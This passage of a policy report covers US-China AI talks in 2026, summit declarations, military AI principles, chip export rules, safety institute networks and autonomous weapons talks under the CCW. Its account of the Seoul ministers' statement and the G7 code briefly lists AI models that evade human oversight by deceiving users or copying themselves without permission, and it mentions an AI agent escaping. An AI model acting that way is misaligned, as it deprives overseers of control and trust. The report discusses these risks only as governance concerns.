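Governments also have an incentive not to report incidents. A government that reports one admits a security failure to its main rival and may reveal something about what its best models can do. If it stays silent, the rival may never find out. So the channel will probably work best for incidents the other side would have noticed anyway, where it helps to explain that nobody intended an attack. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

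### Bessent's speech and the November round

On 10 November, Bessent described the American plans in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue listed none of these work areas. Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was operating yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

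It is unclear whether the next round of the dialogue took place in November, as both governments had promised. Some observers expected it to coincide with the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and The Korea Times interpreted the White House's deadline that way in September. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news group UDN, reported that the two sides had confirmed a separate date, 27 November, and that officials were already working on the agenda and participant list.

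The separate date is the more believable of the two. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met in Shenzhen, Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("China-US AI dialogue: what should be discussed next", 2026) still described the round as due that month, so the leaders' conversation probably did not count as the round. The article was published too early to show whether officials kept to the date of 27 November. Abiri wanted the two governments to move on from general risks to what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to what Bessent had promised to discuss.

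### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met on 19 November at a state guesthouse in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The report's passage on AI does not mention military decisions. The United States had not yet published its own account when the Chinese one appeared.

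The claim about military decisions comes from Bessent, who made it to CNBC the next day in several versions, with important differences in scope. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

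Many warships carry a gun that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor could not react in time. This automatic mode might break the agreement under Bessent's first version, but it would not under the other two, because shooting down a missile is not a major operation.

All three versions would allow an officer to approve a program's list of 200 targets for an air campaign in ten minutes, with no time to check any of them, because a human was involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clearly defined limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He added that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, which would increase that pressure.

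Legally, an agreement does not have to be in writing. In 1933, an international court held Norway to an oral assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat. The minister had recorded his own words, so nobody doubted what he had said. In the Shenzhen case, however, the only public source is a television interview with the US Treasury secretary, whose wording varied. Verification would be difficult even with an agreed text, because neither government can inspect the other's command software, and a system that requires human approval today may not require it after an update. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

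The understanding does not oblige either government to do anything in particular, but it may still be useful. An American or Chinese official who wants to stop a weapons project can now argue that the project contradicts what their president agreed to, and negotiators can start from the understanding when drafting a more exact agreement. If Bessent described it correctly, it also covers much more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But the Lima statement appeared in both governments' written accounts, so each could quote the other's words.

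### Trade negotiators in charge of AI

Two governments do not need a voting rule, since either can end the talks. What each can get depends on how well it would do without a deal and on what else it can offer or withhold, so it matters that the AI talks are part of the trade talks. Bessent and He Lifeng lead both, and UDN reported that officials were preparing the November round within the existing trade consultation mechanism.

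In September, the leaders announced the AI dialogue alongside a list of economic measures. A new Board of Trade, which they had agreed in May to create, agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction. China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of the next two years. In November, the two sides were still arguing about the details. Washington wanted China to buy more farm goods and to supply rare earths and other critical minerals, while Beijing linked larger farm purchases to the tariff cuts.

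There is no sign that either side explicitly traded an AI promise for a tariff concession. AI and trade seem to be linked because the same people negotiate both on the same calendar. One advantage is that Bessent and He Lifeng have direct access to their presidents and meet often, so AI gets attention that a separate technical committee might not get. The same two people could also settle both issues if China wanted something on chips and the United States wanted something on incident reports.

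The drawback is that a trade dispute can affect the AI talks. China extended its suspension of a 24% tariff on American goods by only two months, to 10 January 2027. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. These deadlines let Beijing renew pressure on Washington at short notice. As a result, the two governments may find the dialogue hardest to use during a crisis, which is when it is meant to be used.

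The arrangement also depends heavily on the two leaders. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would have no trouble while both men stayed in power, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In the same article, William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected more confrontation once a new Congress takes office in January, because Democrats were signalling that they would push for stricter chip controls. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center told VOA that Congress could complicate matters through hearings and investigations, but that the White House would still have much of the influence. Trump has two years left in office, and nothing in the published accounts would oblige his successor to continue the dialogue.

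### The chip rule of November 2026

Three or four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued a rule on renting computing power. American law already restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. It was less clear about Chinese companies using those chips over the internet, for example in Malaysian data centres. BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover computing power provided as a service.

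Under the new rule, a supplier that knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs an American licence if the centre will give a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold is less than 0.05% of China's estimated stock of computing power.

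The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre abroad later starts renting out this much capacity to a Chinese company, its operator needs permission, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under similar restrictions face the same limits. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence, because American officials see a higher risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. These five governments do not take part in the US-China talks, but much of the burden of the rivalry falls on their data centres.

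The rule was expected to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Unusually, BIS (2026) stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury, which Bessent runs, therefore leads the AI dialogue with China and also helped write the latest restriction on Chinese AI companies. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the American law firm WilmerHale took the BIS wording as evidence of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. Bessent later played down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on chip restrictions.

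China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. But Xi went ahead with the summit and welcomed Trump at the airport, which Chinese leaders almost never do. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Beijing wanted to stay close to Trump because others in his administration were driving the new controls.

Neither the September agreements nor anything published from Shenzhen limits what either government may do about chips, tariffs, minerals or the training of new models. American officials probably would not talk without that freedom. Bessent argued that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. The United States can more easily keep the two separate because it controls the chips, but China considers access to computing power part of the subject, as it did in Geneva in 2024.

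### The meeting with Russia and the absent Europeans

After lunch on 19 November, the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, joined Trump and Xi for the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. They spoke for about 80 minutes, mainly about nuclear weapons and the wars in Ukraine and Iran. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals had expired in February.

Chinese state media and the Kremlin announced afterwards that the three had agreed on a "peace declaration". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026), the three pledged to uphold strategic stability, seek reforms of the United Nations and increase oil supplies, and argued that state officials should be immune from prosecution by the International Criminal Court. A White House statement repeated the old statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought"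 and promised talks on nuclear risks. Press accounts of the declaration mention no commitment on AI.

Kang reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers. If created, it could overlap with the AI incident channel, since both would have to handle accidents such as an AI system interfering with nuclear warning systems.

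Jonathan Eyal of RUSI, a British defence think-tank, found the attack on international courts the most interesting part. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," he said. According to the Argentine news site Impacto Castex, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, criticised the exclusion of the European Union for not being a Pacific power, arguing that the main global powers are the United States, China and the EU. He also thought the three leaders disagreed about practically everything and so could not reach any agreement.

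Whether his first point holds depends on the subject. The choice of Russia is easy to defend for nuclear weapons, since Russia and the United States each hold more than 5,000 warheads and China holds more than 600. On AI, Russia has no laboratory near the frontier, and American chip controls apply to its companies too. The EU would have a better claim to a third seat in AI talks because of its market and regulations, though it has little computing power of its own. An AI agreement between the United States and China could work without the EU's signature, so Europeans have reason to worry about a habit of leaving them out.

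### China's support for the United Nations

China says it wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated this three days after the Washington summit and called the dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for global governance. The Chinese commentary on the November agenda also included a call for more countries to have a voice.

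The two positions are compatible up to a point. Two governments can agree on whom to phone when an AI agent escapes, and this takes nothing away from the UN. But if they wrote general rules for AI between themselves, the UN would not have a central role, because its other members would receive a finished text, much as they did in Copenhagen. So far the bilateral talks have stayed well short of writing such rules.

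China also risks little by supporting the UN, because it can veto anything binding in the Security Council. This support wins goodwill among countries that are not part of the bilateral talks, and China keeps its own place in them. The United States is much less interested in a UN role. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

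### How much to expect

Most specialists who have commented on the talks expect little from them soon, whether or not they support them. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. McGuire suspects that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, though he accepts that talking could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University warned against "excessive illusions" about what summits can change, though he thought the Shenzhen meeting was the friendliest of the year.

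The supporters mostly argue that small steps are worth taking. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would be content at first for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do at home to reduce them. Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that federal cooperation might be slow and that his state could go first.

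The two camps disagree about whether a modest exchange leads to a larger one. The record since 2024 gives the sceptics more support. Two years after Lima, the leaders have added a dialogue, a channel with no public definition of an incident, and an unwritten understanding about weapons, while the chip controls have become stricter. The supporters' best argument is that a working channel would be valuable even if it led to nothing more, because one misread intrusion could do more harm than years of slow diplomacy. That argument holds only if the channel exists in practice, with people at both ends who know what to report.

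Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in mid-December. The tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods still need a final agreement, and the trade truce ends on 10 January, so the two leaders will have to divide their time between AI and these trade issues.

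## The AI summits, the G7 and the network of safety institutes

The United States and China each publish their own account of their bilateral talks, whereas each international AI summit produces a single declaration, and governments that dislike it can decline to sign. Four summits have taken place since 2023, in the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India. None had a charter, a fixed membership or a vote. The United States and China both signed the first and fourth declarations, but the text changed a great deal between the two.

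### How a summit decides without a vote

The host government picks the subject, chooses the guests and writes the first draft. Its officials send the draft to other governments, collect comments and decide which ones to accept. By the time ministers arrive, the text is usually almost finished, and the main open question is who will sign it.

The EU's internal papers show roughly how early this happens. The European Commission needs the member states' approval before it can endorse a non-binding text for the whole EU, so their governments have to see the text in advance. Before the Paris summit of February 2025 they voted in writing. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), the vote ended on the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, with all of them in favour. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive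 and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, is almost the same as the version France published on 11 February. The most visible change was in one sentence, where a claim to have worked towards a map of existing AI governance became a looser reference to discussions in other forums.

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 followed the same pattern. The Austrian Parliament's page *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026) shows the European Commission preparing to join talks on the text in mid-January. By 10 February, eight days before the summit, delegations had the revised draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). That draft matches the final declaration nearly word for word, and only the list of endorsing countries was missing, with "A", "B" and "C" as placeholders.

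A government that wants different wording therefore has to persuade the host in the weeks before the summit. After that it can only sign or refuse. Threatening to refuse is weaker than objecting under consensus, because hosts want the most important countries to sign but can decide that the wording matters more.

Companies, researchers and campaign groups also attend these meetings. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that states nevertheless keep the decisive say over the agenda, the negotiations and the implementation of what they agree. He based this partly on his own observation of UN and military AI meetings. The Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) blurred the distinction between states and other participants a little. Its signatories form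 one numbered list, with states first and the company Hugging Face, a French university and a European consumer group further down. No rule defined who counted as a participant, so there was little reason to check the list, and Estonia appears on it twice.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, held the first summit at Bletchley Park and limited it to the dangers of frontier AI. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described the summit as unique in taking seriously the possibility that companies might succeed in building artificial general intelligence (AGI).

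Sunak invited China, over objections from some members of his own party, but not Russia. Twenty-eight countries and the EU took part. Chinese officials attended on the first day, when the participants published the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed. On the second day, Sunak met leading AI companies and a smaller group of like-minded governments. This group, which did not include China, produced the summit's most practical result, an understanding that the governments would help test new models before and after release.

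The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Natorski notes that it names cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of particular concern. It requires no action on them beyond continued cooperation.

The United States signed but did not leave the agenda entirely to Britain. Lawless (2023) reported in *Countries at UK summit vow to tackle AI's 'catastrophic' risks* that Vice President Kamala Harris wanted action on "the full spectrum" of AI risks, not only existential threats. The Biden administration also used the summit to announce an American AI safety institute, just as Sunak was setting up a British one. American companies made most of the models that the two institutes would want to test.

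### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit in two sessions, each with its own guest list and text. Leaders met online on 21 May, without China. Ten countries and the EU signed the resulting Seoul Declaration: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They also agreed to work towards a network of AI safety institutes.

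Ministers met in person the next day, and this time China attended. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, but China did not.

The ministers' statement describes risk more specifically than any other summit text. The dangers it lists include models that give non-state groups meaningful help in making or using chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight, for example by deceiving users or copying themselves without permission. The ministers also wanted to identify thresholds, meaning levels of risk that would be severe unless developers took precautions, and they hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit in France.

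Sixteen companies made separate promises, known as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework explaining which risks it would treat as intolerable, how it would measure them and what it would do as a model approached its risk threshold. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, signed the commitments even though its government did not sign the ministers' statement.

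### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit, invited participants from more than 100 countries and gave most of the programme to investment and economic opportunity. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, organisers of sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks had to arrange them at short notice in hotels around the city, and the discussion of the new International AI Safety Report, the scientific study that began at Bletchley, took place in a back room. France had other priorities and, as host, shifted the agenda away from safety without any government voting on the change.

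The statement commits its signatories to "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI and to narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries. It praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but the only risks it names are those to information integrity. It omits the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul to work on.

China, India and most European countries signed the Paris declaration. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives the total as 60 countries, but the published list has 57, counting Estonia once. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. Of the other countries that signed at Bletchley, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are also missing from the Paris list, although their absence does not prove that they refused.

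The United States never formally explained its decision, and the Law Gazette reported that it declined to give reasons. Before the summit ended, The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* reported that American officials had raised concerns about the wording. *The Times*, as relayed by Ó hÉigeartaigh, had reported more precise conditions: the text should not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The published statement meets only the first condition, which the draft of 7 February had already met. Vice President JD Vance's speech came closest to a public explanation. *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) reported his warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. He also told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety.

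The British government did not sign the statement because it thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security". Five months later, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated both reasons almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, and pointed out that the United Kingdom had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

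The US government's stated objection was to regulation, whereas the British government said it wanted more substance on security. Downing Street denied that it had followed the Trump administration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to say what exactly in the statement the British government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

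The British explanation is harder to accept after the next summit, where the United Kingdom and the United States both signed the New Delhi declaration. That text has even less on global governance than the Paris statement and refers only vaguely to "potential security aspects". A wish to stay close to the United States would explain both British decisions better than the stated reasons do, although the United Kingdom had also been seeking closer ties with India, and by then almost every participant was signing.

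### New Delhi, February 2026

India co-chaired the Paris summit and then built the next one around development. That summit's declaration opens with a Sanskrit motto meaning "welfare for all" and follows seven "Chakras", or pillars, covering subjects such as skills, science and energy efficiency. The host's influence is clearer here than in any of the earlier texts.

American influence is harder to demonstrate, but the text comes close to meeting the conditions that Washington had reportedly set for Paris. It does not mention existential risk or the United Nations, and it presents AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources as a reason to build more efficient systems. It also refers to respect for national sovereignty and to "industry-led voluntary measures". India may have wanted all of this anyway, since it has its own AI industry to develop. But it had seen the United States refuse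 to sign the Paris statement and had reason to avoid the same disputes, so the United States may have had a de facto veto.

The summit took place on 18 and 19 February. Observers expected the declaration on Friday the 20th, but it came out late on Saturday, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The wording had barely changed since 10 February, so India probably spent the extra time collecting endorsements, and the number kept rising afterwards. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two organisations on the Saturday. The official copy from the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a page on an Indian public information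 site, gives a total of 91.

Russia, which was not invited to Bletchley, is among the signatories, as are Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Governments at war with one another could sign because the text commits them to so little. It describes its initiatives and principles as "voluntary" ten times and never uses the words "risk" or "safety". Many participants had hoped that the summit would help countries other than the United States and China influence the direction of AI, and Fortune reported that some of them left with mixed feelings. Such disappointment has encouraged proposals to rebuild the summits around a core group of leading states.

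| Declaration | Signatories | United States | China | Most specific risks in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Catastrophic harm, especially through cybersecurity and biotechnology |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight |
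| Paris, February 2025 | 57 states and various organisations | Refused | Signed | Harm to information integrity |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Signed | Signed | None |

Both leading powers accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, so the pattern in the table does not mean that a text must be vague before both will sign it. The change of government in Washington between Seoul and Paris probably explains more. The Biden administration had supported this kind of language and set up an institute to work on such risks. Under Trump, the United States first refused to sign a text with little about frontier risks, then signed one with nothing about them. The hosts of those two summits also shifted the subject towards investment and development, which made it easier for governments to drop the harder questions.

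### The military summits

According to a footnote, the Paris statement, like the earlier summits, concerns only civilian uses of AI. A separate series of meetings, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers military uses. The Netherlands started it in The Hague in February 2023 with South Korea's help, South Korea hosted the second meeting in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. The hosts invite governments, companies and researchers, and end each meeting by presenting a non-binding text for states to endorse.

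ABC Color's *Más de 30 Estados firman un manifiesto* (2026) says more than 1,500 people from 80 countries attended in A Coruña, though other reports give 85 countries. Thirty-five countries endorsed the text, *Pathways to Action*, on the day. The list in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45 as Japan, Australia and others joined. It does not include Costa Rica, which the press had counted among the first 35.

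| REAIM summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35, later 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The first two rows follow *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) by RSIS, a research institute in Singapore. A Reuters story in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), reports that China joined neither of the earlier texts, but it treats them as one document. RSIS is the better source because it compared the three summits one by one.

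The 2026 text contains 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". An expert commission set up through the REAIM process had wanted a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts. The text includes none of these. RSIS was not surprised, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals and governments are wary of paying for new bodies.

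Nobody could block the text in A Coruña, but the American attitude still seems to have reduced the number of signatures. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that governments unsure where they will stand with Washington find it hard to sign principles it might oppose. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable with policies more concrete than before. The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not show which mattered more. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do.

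China and the United States have both made commitments to each other that they would not endorse in this wider setting. China did not endorse the Seoul text of 2024, which included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, two months before Xi made the Lima commitment with Biden. In February 2026, neither government endorsed principles that included human responsibility for AI weapons, nine months before the understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen. China's representative in A Coruña nonetheless spoke warmly of openness and cooperation with all countries, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Each government may think such a promise is worth making only if its main rival makes it too. The two governments can also control the meaning of a promise more easily when no other country has signed it.

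In 2023, the United States also launched its own forum, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 countries eventually endorsed. Horowitz and Kahn now want REAIM to take over some of the declaration's work on helping other militaries build their skills.

They argue that middle powers should go ahead with REAIM without worrying much about how far the United States and China participate. As with rules on police use of AI, a country can benefit even if China doesn't take part, for instance by learning from others how to test a targeting system or train its officers. Limits on what weapons may do are harder, because a state that expects to fight an opponent with faster automated systems has little reason to slow down its own.

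### The G7 and its supporters

The G7 countries, by contrast, wrote their texts as a small group for others to join later. Their leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit, under Japan's presidency. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, they published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The seven governments and the EU had negotiated both without China, India or any developing country.

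The code consists of eleven voluntary actions. Developers should test their models for dangers before release, including with outside testers, watch for misuse afterwards, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. They should also protect the models against theft and develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated content. The dangers to consider include help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves. The code is more specific about risks and duties than the Bletchley Declaration, but it addresses companies and does not commit any government to regulate them.

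Japan then looked for support outside the G7. In May 2024, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at a meeting of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris. It began with 49 countries and regions, more than had signed at Bletchley. Members support the principles and the code as the G7 wrote them. They can discuss how to apply them, but joining gives them no right to reopen the text. The arrangement resembles the concentric circles of the trade negotiations, except that a government outside the inner circle need not accept or reject anything and can ignore the process without penalty, as China has done.

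The OECD created a reporting system for companies to describe how they follow the code. About twenty organisations, many of them American or Japanese, submitted the first reports in 2025. The system relies on the companies' own accounts, but readers can compare their answers to the same questions.

The G7 presidency rotates every January, and its holder decides how much attention AI receives. Japan kept the subject near the top of the agenda in 2023, and Italy continued the work in 2024. Canada hosted the 2025 summit at Kananaskis. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) found that the discussions there mostly left out the governance of leading models. The leaders' statement on "AI for prosperity" was mainly about growth. It came with a "GovAI Grand Challenge" to speed up the use of AI in government and a roadmap to help smaller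 companies adopt it. France took over the presidency in 2026 and the United States is due to follow in 2027, so the government most opposed to international regulation will soon control the agenda.

Shamir and Khullar argue that the G7 could do much more, because its members control most of the AI supply chain and already cooperate on security. In their view, the members could run joint research on dangerous capabilities, share intelligence on AI-enabled attacks, and build on the code's reporting system without giving up any competitive advantage. Their argument is strong on shared threats. But the G7's control of the supply chain is mostly American, with important contributions from Japan and Europe. If Washington loses interest, the other six can keep meeting but cannot replace its contribution.

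### The network of safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and develops methods for testing them. After the United Kingdom and the United States created theirs, the leaders in Seoul agreed that such bodies should cooperate. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

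Nine of the network's ten members, eight countries and the EU, had signed the Seoul Declaration. Kenya was the only member that had not taken part in the leaders' session. China, which had attended only the ministers' session in Seoul, was not a member. Britain and Korea's decision about whom to invite to which session thus largely determined who later joined the network.

China has its own counterpart, which Ó hÉigeartaigh describes as an association of several testing centres in Beijing and Shanghai whose experts came to Paris and called for cooperation on AI risks. He suggests that Singapore, which has good relations with both China and the West, could help the two sides develop a common understanding of those risks. China looks unlikely to join the network formally, because the network's members discuss how to find weaknesses in models, and that knowledge can also help an attacker.

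The United States chaired the network at first. Members began with joint tests, in which several institutes ran the same evaluations on one model and compared the results. Differences in language and method noticeably affected the scores, which is the kind of problem a technical network can fix without a treaty. Members do not vote on anything important. Influence depends on who has testers, computing power and access to unreleased models. The British and American institutes are well ahead on all three, and most of the others have to learn from them.

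The network's purpose then changed along with its leading members. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and in June the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which now works mainly on standards, national security risks and the assessment of foreign models, including Chinese ones. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" and "institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom took over as its coordinator. The Trump administration can more easily support a body that measures models than one that promises to make them safe. The technical work has stayed much the same, so the members may have made only a small concession to keep the United States in.

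British leadership depends on the same condition. The United Kingdom has one of the strongest testing teams in the world, but the US government can cut off its access to American models, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed. As coordinator, the UK can organise the work and set the meeting agenda, but it can't guarantee that there will be a model to test.

### Did the signatures change anything?

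Bletchley had the clearest effects on governments. The British and American institutes, the network and the International AI Safety Report all stem at least partly from it. Sunak and the Biden administration would probably have created their institutes without a declaration, but the summit gave them a date to work towards and an audience. The Seoul ministers' promise on risk thresholds was less successful. No joint proposal appeared in Paris, and the governments that had signed faced no consequences, partly because the host of the next summit did not ask for one.

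The companies' commitments from Seoul are easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by a set date. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, found that twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025. The three Chinese signatories and Mistral were not among the twelve.

Three of the twelve, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the summit had little influence on them. The others came later, several of them, including Meta's, Microsoft's and Amazon's, in the days just before or during the Paris summit, which was the deadline. This timing is good evidence that the promise changed what some companies did. It worked even though no government could punish companies for breaking it, probably because journalists and researchers could easily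 see which ones had published.

Lily Stelling and her colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since few young industries would do well on criteria written for mature ones. They still suggest that most of the frameworks leave important steps unexplained, such as how a company would show that a precaution works before relying on it.

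Companies also interpret their promises for themselves. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March 2025 but did not publish safety information about it until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul, which included openness about its safety testing. Google answered that it was keeping them, and no body had the authority to decide who was right.

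The summit commitments may have had their largest effect through legislation. California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a similar duty for companies that sign it. Legislators could require these frameworks without much resistance because the leading companies were already writing them. Part of what those companies promised voluntarily at a summit is now an obligation with penalties.

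## Autonomous weapons under a consensus rule

The REAIM summits on military AI end in texts that governments can endorse or ignore. In Geneva, governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that can produce binding law. It restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Its 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, decide by consensus.

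An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. For example, a soldier might launch a drone that circles a valley and strikes any vehicle its software recognises as a tank. The soldier would not know which vehicle it would hit or when. The parties discuss such weapons in a group of governmental experts, made up mostly of diplomats and military lawyers. After years of argument, the group settled on a working description in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The description covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a person intervening. It was provisional, because the group would not treat any part of the text as final until it had agreed on the whole.

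### What the written rules provide

The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) has a one-sentence rule on decisions, which refers the parties to Article 8 of the convention. The document does not contain the word "consensus" or any procedure for voting on proposals.

Article 8 of the convention covers amendments and new protocols, which are separate agreements on particular weapons that states can join individually. Any party may propose a protocol on a new kind of weapon. The UN Secretary-General then asks all parties for their views and, if a majority agrees, calls a conference open to every state. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by a coalition of campaign groups, puts that majority at 65 parties. The conference can then adopt the protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which governments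 adopted without a vote in 1980.

This reference to 1980 is the main legal basis for consensus. The parties also use consensus for everything else, including their annual meetings, their five-yearly review conferences, and the agenda of each meeting. The written rules therefore allow a majority to open negotiations on a protocol, but probably not to finish them.

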